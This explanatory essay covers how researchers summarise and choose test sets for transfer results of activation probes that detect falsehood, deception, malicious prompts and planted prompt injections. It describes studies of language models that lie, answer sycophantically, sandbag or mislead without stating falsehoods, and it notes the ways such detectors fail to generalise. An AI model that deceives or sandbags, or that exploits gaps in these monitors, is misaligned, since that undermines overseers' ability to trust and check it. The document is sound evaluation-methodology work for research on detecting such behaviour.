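# Summary Scores and Test-Set Choice in Reporting Probe Transfer

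## What a probe transfer result is and how it gets reduced to one score

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. Researchers train probes to tell true statements from false ones, honest answers from deceptive ones, and ordinary requests from malicious ones. Probes are appealing partly because they add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. But a lie detector or a misuse filter is useful only if it works on text unlike its training data, so researchers also run transfer tests, which evaluate the probe on datasets not used in training. A single paper may contain dozens of these tests, but readers tend to remember one summary number.

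Probes can score much lower on other datasets than on the ones they were trained on. On five small open models, deception probes scored about 0.9 on held-out examples from their training datasets but averaged 0.47 over 30 tests on other datasets, where guessing would give 0.5.

### From activations to a decision

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector, or list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are called activations or hidden states, and the running vector to which each layer adds its output is called the residual stream. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each vector has 8,192 entries. A 500-token text therefore produces 40,000 vectors, and researchers must choose which ones to use as input to the probe.

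Papers differ in which layer and tokens they take activations from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model at the final token of the user's message. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a middle layer at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, because their earlier experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole sentence there. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, average the activations over the tokens of the model's response.

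Call the chosen vector h. A linear probe consists of a vector of weights w, one weight for each entry of h, and a single number b, the offset. Its score is a dot product plus the offset:

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Suppose a toy model's activations have only three entries. With w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.0), b = −0.2 and h = (2, −1, 0.5), the dot product is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6 and the score s is 0.4. Logistic regression, a common way of fitting w and b to labelled examples, also converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which here is 0.60. Marks and Tegmark use a simpler method. They centre the data, then set w to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, with no offset.

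To turn a score into a decision, the probe needs a threshold above which the monitor flags the text. The usual default is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, so the monitor would flag the toy example above. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) compares three thresholds for probes that screen what an AI agent reads (emails, web pages, files) for instructions planted by an attacker. The first is the default. The second is set so that the probe flags 1% of normal content in the applications it trained on, and the third so that it flags 1% of normal content in the application under test. Setting the third threshold requires normal content from the new application but no examples of attacks.

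Raising the offset has the same effect as lowering the threshold by the same amount. Either change moves the line between flagged and unflagged texts without changing the texts' ranking by score. Some of the measures below depend only on that ranking, and others depend on where the line falls.

### What a held-out score leaves open

The simplest way to test a probe is to hold out part of the dataset it is trained on. For example, Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. This detects a probe that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to separate the labels in this dataset but has no necessary connection with the property the researcher cares about. The held-out 20% came from the same source as the rest, so a shortcut that worked in training will also work in the test.

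Kale and Vishwanath describe an easily missed confound in the standard evaluation of probes for planted instructions. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read a planted instruction, and the negatives are the other moments of the same attacked conversations. Positives therefore differ from negatives in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read, so a probe that tracked position and length could look like a good detector of attacks.

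A probe can also use a cruder shortcut, which is to recognise the dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin assembles a benchmark of malicious and harmless prompts with 17 test datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those eleven, recognising the dataset is enough to determine the label. The harmless prompts include the Enron emails, which are real company correspondence, and the malicious ones include WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A probe could label both correctly from their formatting alone, without detecting what makes a request malicious.

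Truth probes face a subtler version of this problem. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets consists of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85. When "not" is inserted into every statement, the correlation becomes −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that had learned to detect likely text would do well on held-out examples from the first dataset, but that score alone would give little warning that the probe would tend to reverse the labels on the negated statements.

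Good probe performance shows that information about a property is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its output, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Better test data cannot remove this limit. Belinkov also writes the reported performance as a function of the probe, the data used to train and test the probe, the model, and the model's training data. A score of 87.8, his example, cannot be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

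### The transfer matrix

Testing a probe on other datasets provides part of the missing comparison. Suppose a researcher has three invented datasets for detecting deception. Quiz contains true and false answers to factual questions, Role-play contains dialogues in which a character lies or tells the truth, and Sales contains honest and misleading sales emails. She trains one probe on each dataset and tests every probe on all three. The results form a transfer matrix, with one row for each source dataset (used for training) and one column for each target dataset (used for testing). The scores are AUROCs, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

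| Trained on | Tested on Quiz | Tested on Role-play | Tested on Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Role-play | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Sales | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.98. Their source and target are the same dataset, so they are the held-out scores whose weakness the previous paragraphs described. The six off-diagonal cells, where source and target differ, are the transfer results. The two kinds of cell are often computed from different amounts of data. Marks and Tegmark use the remaining 20% of a dataset for a diagonal cell and the full test dataset for off-diagonal cells.

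Each row shows how well one source transfers. Leaving out the diagonal, the Quiz probe averages 0.78 on the other two datasets and the Role-play probe averages 0.60, so Quiz looks like the better training set. Each column shows how hard one target is. Quiz is easy for probes trained on the other two datasets, which average 0.83, and Sales is hard, with an average of 0.58. The matrix need not be symmetric. Training on Sales and testing on Quiz gives 0.88, while the reverse gives 0.74. The Role-play probe's 0.42 on Sales is worse than chance because the probe tends to give honest emails higher deception scores than misleading ones.

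Transfer tables commonly put sources in rows and targets in columns, as *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) does for detectors of hallucinated answers (fluent but false ones). Some papers swap the axes, so the labels need checking first. Some also add rows, such as the one Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues include for a probe trained on all their datasets together. Every target in that row also contributed training data, so its cells are more like the diagonal than the transfer results around them and need to be handled separately.

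### Scores and summaries

Two of the terms needed from here on describe how to score a single cell.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is computed as the share of all positive-negative pairs that are in the right order, with a tie counting as half. If three deceptive texts score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, then seven of the nine pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.78. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the textbook formula for scores that follow a bell curve within each class, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class, and Φ is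 the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98.

Thresholded accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a stated threshold. In the six-text example, four texts are classified correctly at a threshold of 0 (67%) and five at a threshold of 0.35 (83%). The AUROC is 0.78 in both cases. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which examines probes for harmful requests, makes the general point that the number of requests a threshold will misclassify cannot be determined from a ranking alone.

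The other three terms concern the step from many tests to one number.

The off-diagonal mean is the average over all cells whose source and target differ. In the invented matrix, the off-diagonal mean is 0.72, the diagonal mean is 0.97, and the average over all nine cells is 0.80.

Worst-case transfer is the lowest score among the cells or targets considered, here 0.42. It can also summarize a single column. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audits systems that look for unusual events in surveillance video. For each test dataset, it lists the mean and lowest scores of systems built on other datasets.

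Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing means training a probe on every dataset but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin writes the result for dataset i as the chosen metric applied to a probe trained on every dataset except i and tested on i. The researcher with three datasets would train on Role-play and Sales together and test on Quiz, then do the same for the other two, and get three scores. She cannot calculate these scores from the matrix, because each comes from a new probe with a broader training set than any in the matrix.

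A paper can report more than one of these figures. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a short paragraph to describe the four-by-four matrix for its hallucination detector, giving the diagonal mean, the mean of the 12 off-diagonal cells, the strongest and weakest row averages, and a value that every off-diagonal cell exceeds.

### The choices behind "the probe generalises"

Suppose the researcher now writes that her probes generalise across datasets, with a score of 0.72. Before writing this, she made several decisions, roughly in this order.

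1. She has decided which datasets count as new. Had she never collected Sales, the matrix would have two off-diagonal cells, 0.82 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.80 and a worst case of 0.78. The Quiz and Role-play probes themselves would be the same. An extra dataset made by negating the Quiz statements would also change the mean, and it is debatable whether such a close relative is a new dataset at all.

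2. She has decided which examples to remove before testing. Public datasets borrow from each other, and a target may contain near-duplicates of training examples, texts that differ only in details that do not matter to the task. Leaving them in turns part of a transfer test back into a test on familiar material.

3. She has chosen how to score each cell. AUROC asks only for a good ranking. Accuracy asks for a threshold as well, and the result then depends on whether she fixed that threshold with the source data or tuned it on the target.

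4. She has picked a summary. The off-diagonal mean gives 0.72 and the worst case gives 0.42, and she could have quoted the best row or run LODO. With LODO there is one more fork, since she can average the scores of the separate datasets or pool all the held-out predictions and compute one score from the mixture.

5. She has selected a layer, a type of probe and perhaps a threshold, and the data she used for the selection matter. Kale and Vishwanath choose the layer with a held-out 20% of the probe's own training data. Scores there are nearly perfect at most layers, so among the layers within 0.005 of the best they take the one closest to the middle of the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues instead settle on layer 33, logistic regression and averaged tokens according to how well probes transferred among their five main truth datasets. That is a sensible way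 to find a probe that transfers. It also means that the transfer scores among those five datasets helped to pick the probe that they then describe, whereas the scores on the study's other datasets did not.

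## Choosing which datasets count as new

A dataset counts as unseen if it supplied none of the probe's training examples. This is a weak condition, because a researcher who trains a probe on statements about cities could meet it by testing on statements about companies in the same wording, or on transcripts of a model lying to a customer. Either dataset would get a column in the transfer matrix and the same weight in the off-diagonal mean.

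A probe might be trained on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A target dataset can differ from that training data in at least six ways.

| What changes | A target that mainly changes this |
|---|---|
| Topic | "The atomic number of hydrogen is 1" |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Germany" |
| Sentence form | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille, Berlin" |
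| Task format | The original statement, placed after the question "Is the following correct?" |
| Writer | Statements about cities that the language model wrote itself |
| Kind of lie | Replies in which a model denies knowing something it does know |

For a probe for malicious text, the last row would be the kind of attack. For example, planted instructions for an agent to reveal a password and to delete files are two different kinds.

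Many targets change several of these at once, but some change only one. A good score on a target that changes only one is weak evidence that the probe can handle changes in the others. An early dispute over truth probes was about this problem.

### Held-out topics and negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in sentences from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the 1 with a number from another row makes the sentence false. ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and human annotators checked them. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe.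 Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

About half of the statements are true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy. Accuracy averaged 71% with the best layer of OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With LLaMA2-7b, it averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell argued that a held-out topic forces the classifier to use the model's own internal belief about a statement. But nearly everything except the topic stayed the same, because the training and test statements were mostly short affirmative sentences built by the same method.

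Their second test used a different source of statements, 245 factual sentences that OPT-6.7b generated and human judges labelled. Classifiers trained on all six topics got only 56% to 64% of them right at the default threshold. Part of this drop comes from the threshold, because the classifiers labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Azaria and Mitchell also point out that the model's own sentences are less precise. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

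Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the held-out-topic test on the larger LLaMA 30b and got similarly good results. They then created two new datasets, NegFacts and NegCompanies, by negating some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tested.

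| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The other six affirmative datasets | 0.81–0.83 |
| NegFacts | The same six | 0.37–0.41 |
| NegFacts | All seven affirmative datasets and NegCompanies | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | The other six affirmative datasets | 0.72–0.77 |
| NegCompanies | The same six | 0.43–0.56 |
| NegCompanies | All seven affirmative datasets and NegFacts | 0.57–0.63 |

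Without negated training data, five of the six accuracies are below chance. Even probes trained on the affirmative version of every test statement, and on hundreds of negated statements about the other topic, did only a little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a shortcut, and listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A probe for any of these would do well on all the affirmative datasets, however many topics they covered.

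The same experiments contain a real case of two datasets that are hardly separate. Levinstein and Herrmann added a seventh dataset, Capitals, with 10,000 statements, and their probes scored about 0.97 on it. They note that it overlaps substantially with Cities, which explains some of the accuracy. The choice of datasets moves the average a good deal. At the fourth layer from the end, the seven affirmative accuracies average 0.83. Dropping Capitals gives 0.80, and keeping it while adding the two negated datasets gives 0.74. (Dropping the Capitals score does not fully undo the overlap, since Capitals also helped to train the probe that scored 0.88 on Cities.)

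Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure. They found a two-dimensional subspace in the activations. One direction tracks truth whether or not a sentence is negated, and the other tracks truth with its sign flipped for negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies.

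The choice of layer also affects transfer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On negated city statements, the probes transferred well in the middle layers, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC was close to 0, which means they almost completely reversed true and false. One pair of datasets can therefore produce nearly any score, depending on the layer. The choice of layer does not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, as well as an older model and a non-linear classifier.

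### Changes of form within one subject

Poulis and colleagues also kept the subject fixed, using only the locations of cities, and made the statements harder to check. Probes trained on statements that count over two cities scored about 0.6 on statements that count over five, with the decline starting at three. This may not be purely a failure of transfer, since the activations for true and false versions of the harder statements are already heavily intermixed. A change of format can lower or raise a transfer score. Adding "Is the following correct?" before the same statements lowered scores at many layers for probes trained on the statements alone. But when both source and target included the question, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple city statements.

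Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reverse Azaria and Mitchell's design. They mix topics across the training and test data and transform the statements instead. They conclude that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, which someone who read only the held-out-topic results would not have expected.

Training a second classifier that never sees the activations can help show how much of a transfer score could come from wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. It fits a classifier to short runs of words in the source statements, tests it on the target, and calls the resulting accuracy the transfer floor. The floor is 0.35 from affirmative to negated city statements. It is 0.00 from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements about numbers, presumably because a high first number makes a "larger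 than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. On that second pair, the published probes scored 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B. The 13B probe did about as well as a classifier that uses only surface wording, while the 70B probe did far better but was still close to guessing. A floor well above 0.5 would be a different kind of warning, because it would mean that a classifier can transfer from source to target using wording alone.

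### From kinds of truth to kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues use one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for both near and distant targets. Five of their datasets each cover a different type of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, generated about 1,200 true and false claims for each type except the ethical one. Each of these claims appears as the assistant's answer to "Please tell me a fact." Some false claims add "not", while others change a number or substitute a wrong name. The ethical examples come from an existing dataset and use a different prompt.

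Two further datasets contain lies. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions without any information about the user, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the user's. Compared with the truth datasets, this changes the task format, the writer and the kind of falsehood at once. For expectation-inverted lying, they took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and added a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie.

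Every probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also transferred well to the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and probes trained on lying also transferred poorly to the truth types. The probe trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the pairwise failures do not show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

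Whether these probes "generalise" on average depends on the two lying datasets. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that every transfer between two truth types scores 0.95.

- With the five truth types alone, there are 20 off-diagonal cells and the mean is 0.95.
- Adding the two kinds of lying as targets only adds ten cells at 0.55, and the mean falls to 0.82.
- Using them as sources as well adds five cells at about 0.60 and five at about 0.28, if the sycophancy probe does equally badly on every truth type. The mean is then 0.72, leaving out the two cells between the lying datasets.

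How far apart two datasets are also depends on the model. Ying and colleagues trained a more strongly regularised probe (one with a larger penalty on its weights) on four of the truth types and tested it on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 for the chat version, which has been further trained to act as an assistant. Researchers cannot assume that a target dataset close to the source in one model will be equally close in another.

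### Holding out topics or holding out kinds of lie

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes that studies of lie detectors often validate them on closely related datasets. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, gives a clear example of how good the results can then look. Nyoma trained linear probes on lies and honest answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about one of three topics (geography, science and history, with 12 facts each) and tested each probe on the other two. All six cross-topic AUROCs were 1.000.

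Nyoma acknowledges that all the lies come from prompts with the same role-play template, which invites the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers follow short, direct questions. A probe that recognised the template would therefore get a perfect score on every topic. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the early ones, which is consistent with the probe detecting the template. For future work, Nyoma proposes a stricter test that trains on the role-play lies and tests on lies from a bluffing game. A separate experiment changes both the model family and the format of the lies, and its mean AUROC is 0.821, well above chance. Its method also differs, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the template.

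*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, tested detectors on kinds of lie that were left out of training. The lies came from open models in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false accounts of the model's own reasoning, and sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, then tested them on the other half. These detectors are not probes, but they raise the same question about test data. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training set. On the held-out types, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning.

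Hopkins and colleagues also found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their named lie categories did. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to handle ASCII text transferred well to cases where a model played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. These results are a reason not to take a dataset's label as proof that the dataset is new.

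Activation probes show a similar gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural-network probes on lies that the system prompt had asked for. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that lie type and 0.67 on new ones. It fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral for cases where the model gives a user with harmful intent a different answer from its usual one. The smallest gap on Llama, 0.18, was for a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, much as in training. The 0.67 average also mixes different tests, because Llama had data for all three new lie types, Gemma only for the game, and Mistral and Qwen only for the two types with harmful users. More training data slightly lowered transfer on average, so a larger sample of one kind of lie does not replace a sample of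 a second kind.

What causes a model to lie can also matter. *Did You Lie?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models that lie because of a prompt with 13 models that AISI had trained to lie. Detectors using activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81–0.85 on the prompted models, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. A matrix containing only prompted lies would not have shown this drop, however many topics it covered.

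### How near-copies change the summary

Suppose a researcher has four unrelated datasets, and a probe trained on any one of them scores 0.60 on each of the others. The mean of the 12 off-diagonal cells is then 0.60. She splits each dataset into two near-copies, perhaps by using two slightly different templates, and a probe trained on one copy scores 0.98 on the other. The probes still transfer no better between the original four datasets.

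With eight datasets there are 8 × 7 = 56 off-diagonal cells. Eight of them connect a dataset with its own near-copy and the other 48 connect unrelated datasets:

(8 × 0.98 + 48 × 0.60) / 56 = 0.654

The mean has risen by 0.054, and the worst case is still 0.60. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) scores change much more, because whenever she leaves out one copy of a dataset, the other copy remains in the training data. If the pooled probe does as well on the left-out copy as a probe trained only on the other copy, every LODO score is about 0.98.

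Four equal pairs are a mild case. She could also reach eight datasets by turning one original into five near-copies and leaving the other three alone. Then 20 of the 56 cells would pair one near-copy with another. The table assumes that a pooled probe scores 0.98 when its training data includes a near-copy of the target and 0.60 otherwise.

| Datasets | Off-diagonal mean | Worst case | Mean LODO score |
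|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four pairs of near-copies | 0.654 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Five near-copies and three unrelated | 0.736 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The off-diagonal mean is highest when the datasets include one large family, because the number of within-family cells grows roughly with the square of the family's size. LODO is highest when every dataset has at least one relative. Readers therefore need to know how the datasets are related, as well as how many there are, to interpret either score.

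### Grouping datasets into families

A dataset family is a group of datasets that share a template, text source, generator or topic. Researchers can prevent most of the inflation described above by assigning datasets to families before they train any probes.

1. List each dataset's topic, template, task format and writer, the kind of lie or attack it contains, and the rule that assigned its labels.
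2. Group the datasets that share a feature a probe could exploit. Checking individual examples for overlap is a separate job, and it may show that two supposed families are one.
3. For each pair of source and target, name what changes and what stays the same. "Transfers to new topics within one role-play template" describes Nyoma's result more accurately than "transfers to unseen domains".
4. Report the mean of the within-family cells and the mean of the between-family cells, with the number of cells in each. In the example of the four pairs, that gives 0.98 over 8 cells and 0.60 over 48.

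The second step takes judgement, because datasets can be related in one respect and unrelated in another. Four of the truth types of Ying and colleagues share a generator and a prompt, but fictional and logical truths are different subjects. The four types count as four families if the claim is that a probe works across types of truth, but as one family if the claim is that it works on text from new sources. Under the second grouping, with the same rough figures as before, the 12 within-family cells average 0.95 and the 28 between-family cells average 0.63. A researcher who cannot decide between the groupings can report both, provided she fixed them before seeing the scores.

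### When a target may test a different concept

Researchers can go too far in looking for distant targets. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, by giving misleading answers. There is no obvious reason for a probe for false statements to flag those answers, and a low score on them may only mean that the researcher tested it on something else. Hopkins and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own data, since a model speaking as a company's press officer may be playing a part rather than lying. When they had GPT-5 review their labels, about 25% changed. Including targets like these in an average may lower a probe's score because the researcher used the word "lie" loosely.

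This is a good reason to define the concept carefully, but not to drop a target after the probe has failed on it. Misleading truths belong in the test if the claim is about detecting deception, but can be left out if it is about detecting false statements. Researchers should decide this when they define the labels, before anyone sees a score.

Training a probe on the distant target itself also helps explain a low transfer score. If that probe fails too, the cause may be bad labels or missing information. Hopkins and colleagues found that even detectors trained on false accounts of a model's reasoning missed some of them. In contrast, a probe trained on the sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' study scored above 0.95, so the information was present but the other probes did not detect it. This does not prove that sycophantic lies and false statements are one concept, because a probe trained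 on both could combine two separate signals.

Distant targets can also reveal which concept a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes trained on data where a model answers truthfully. There, the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give, so telling which of the two the probe reads requires a target where they differ, such as one in which the model answers falsely. Similarly, on the expectation-inverted dataset, a probe that tracked literal falsehood would score near 0, and one that tracked defiance of the user's expectations would score near 1. The truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. Testing on more affirmative statements about cities or companies would not have shown this.

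## Finding near-duplicates and shared templates before testing

Two datasets from different families can still share examples, and one dataset can contain many versions of the same example. So besides sorting datasets into families, the researcher has to compare individual examples, both between her training and test data and within the test data. She should do both before she sees any scores.

### Five kinds of overlap

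Suppose the training data include the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". Each test statement below overlaps with it in a different way.

| Overlap | Test statement | What a probe can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | "The city of Paris is in France" | The label it memorised |
| Paraphrase | "Paris is a French city" | The same label, if the two texts have similar activations |
| Pair with opposite labels | "The city of Paris is in Germany" | Nothing useful, since resemblance to the training statement suggests the wrong label |
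| Shared entity, new sentence | "Paris lies on the Seine" | A link between Paris and one of the labels |
| Shared template, new entity | "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" | Any cue that predicts the label only in sentences of this form |

Linear probes can memorise a good deal. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, which is often more than the number of training examples.

Marks and Tegmark's datasets contain several of these overlaps, most by design. For each large city on a list, they wrote one true statement and one false one. They sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. This removes one cue that a probe could have learned from the template. But in a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have their opposite-label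 partner in the training data.

A probe that had only memorised which city goes with which country would get nearly every label wrong on the negated versions of these statements. The same memorisation would help on the conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …"). Marks and Tegmark made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions are true. A probe that labelled each conjunction by the truth of its first half alone would be right on all the true conjunctions and on those whose first half is false, for an accuracy of 50% + 29% = 79%.

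Marks and Tegmark reuse the same cities, which lets them change a sentence's structure while keeping its subject. But this reuse also makes a good score on conjunctions weak evidence that a probe works on facts it has not seen. Their transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is better evidence, because the two datasets share neither entities nor a template. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored above 95% on the Spanish vocabulary.

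### How much duplicates change a score

If a share d of the test examples have a near-duplicate in the training data, then

observed accuracy = d × accuracy on duplicates + (1 − d) × accuracy on new examples

With d = 0.30, an accuracy of 0.98 on the duplicates and 0.70 on the new examples, the observed accuracy is 0.294 + 0.490 = 0.784. The inflation is d times the difference between the two accuracies, here 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084. A large overlap therefore does little harm if the probe is almost as good on new examples. (The formula is exact for accuracy but not for AUROC, which compares pairs of examples, and some pairs contain one duplicate and one new example.)

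*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a real case from another field, involving a model that checks translations of problems into a formal language. No problem identifier appeared in both the training and test data, but 298 of the 950 test rows (31.4%) had the same problem text as a training row. The detection score was 0.982 on those rows and 0.955 on the others. The formula gives 0.963 for the whole test set, close to the reported 0.961, so the overlap added less than 0.01.

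The effect can be much larger for detectors that use activations. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from a language model and trained detectors to find the wrong ones. If a researcher randomly assigns 75% of individual answers to training and 25% to testing, each question has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰) of having answers in both sets. A detector can then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong without learning to recognise a wrong answer.

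Sharma and colleagues compared splitting the data by answer with a split that keeps all the answers to a question together. For two detectors, on two models and four question sets, AUROC was 0.024 to 0.133 higher with the split by answer. In the worst case, a detector that scored 0.68 on new questions scored 0.81 with the split by answer. The two splits produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which split a paper used.

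Leakage can also change which probe looks best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. When no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, one probe on Mistral activations had an AUROC of 0.824, and another, a small neural network, had 0.681. With an ordinary random split, the first probe rose to 0.846 and the neural network rose to 0.867, which put the neural network ahead. Some of that rise may be due to the comparison also switching from repeated splits to a single one.

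The effect is sometimes small. The probes in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) predict a numerical quantity at each position in a long sequence, and neighbouring positions have similar values. A random split, which places test positions between training positions, gave an R² (the share of variation the probe predicts) of 0.986. Testing on entirely different sequences gave 0.976.

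### When leakage lowers a score

Leakage can lower a probe's score when the leaked pairs have opposite labels, though researchers often assume it can only raise the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset that tests what a model does when a passage contradicts what it learned in training. Each example has two versions, one where the passage gives the real answer to a question and one where that answer is replaced with a different name or date of the same type. The probe has to tell which version the model has read.

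When Yen split the rows at random, one version of an example often went into the training set and the other into the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions in the same set gave 0.56. For many test rows, the nearest training example was a near-copy with the opposite label, and the probe seems to have given the test row that label.

The formula still applies, but accuracy is lower on the duplicates than on the new examples. If 80% of the test rows had a partner in training and accuracy on the rest was 0.56, accuracy on the partnered rows must have been about 0.17.

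A leaky split can therefore hide a weak signal or make one appear where none exists. It can also mislead a researcher who chooses a layer by held-out accuracy, because the size of the error may differ between layers. Yen's best layer reached about 0.88 accuracy when the split kept the pairs together.

### Duplicates that all have the same label

Fomin searched the benchmark of malicious and harmless prompts for overlap between datasets. Exact duplicates made up 10.5% of the benchmark. All of them were harmless prompts, such as common instructions and email headers, that appeared in more than one of the harmless-only datasets.

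Duplicates confined to one class affect only one kind of error at a given threshold. Here they make false alarms look rarer without changing the share of malicious prompts the probe catches. They can also distort the choice of threshold. If the 10.5% refers to all 105,000 prompts in the benchmark, there are about 11,000 duplicates, or 27% of the prompts in the five harmless-only datasets. If a researcher sets a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts, and the probe never flags a duplicate, the same threshold would flag 1% / 0.73, or about 1.4%, of new harmless prompts.

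Fomin argues that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, because cross-validation allows some leakage that LODO eliminates. Cross-validation here means mixing all the datasets, splitting the mixture into five parts and testing on each part in turn.

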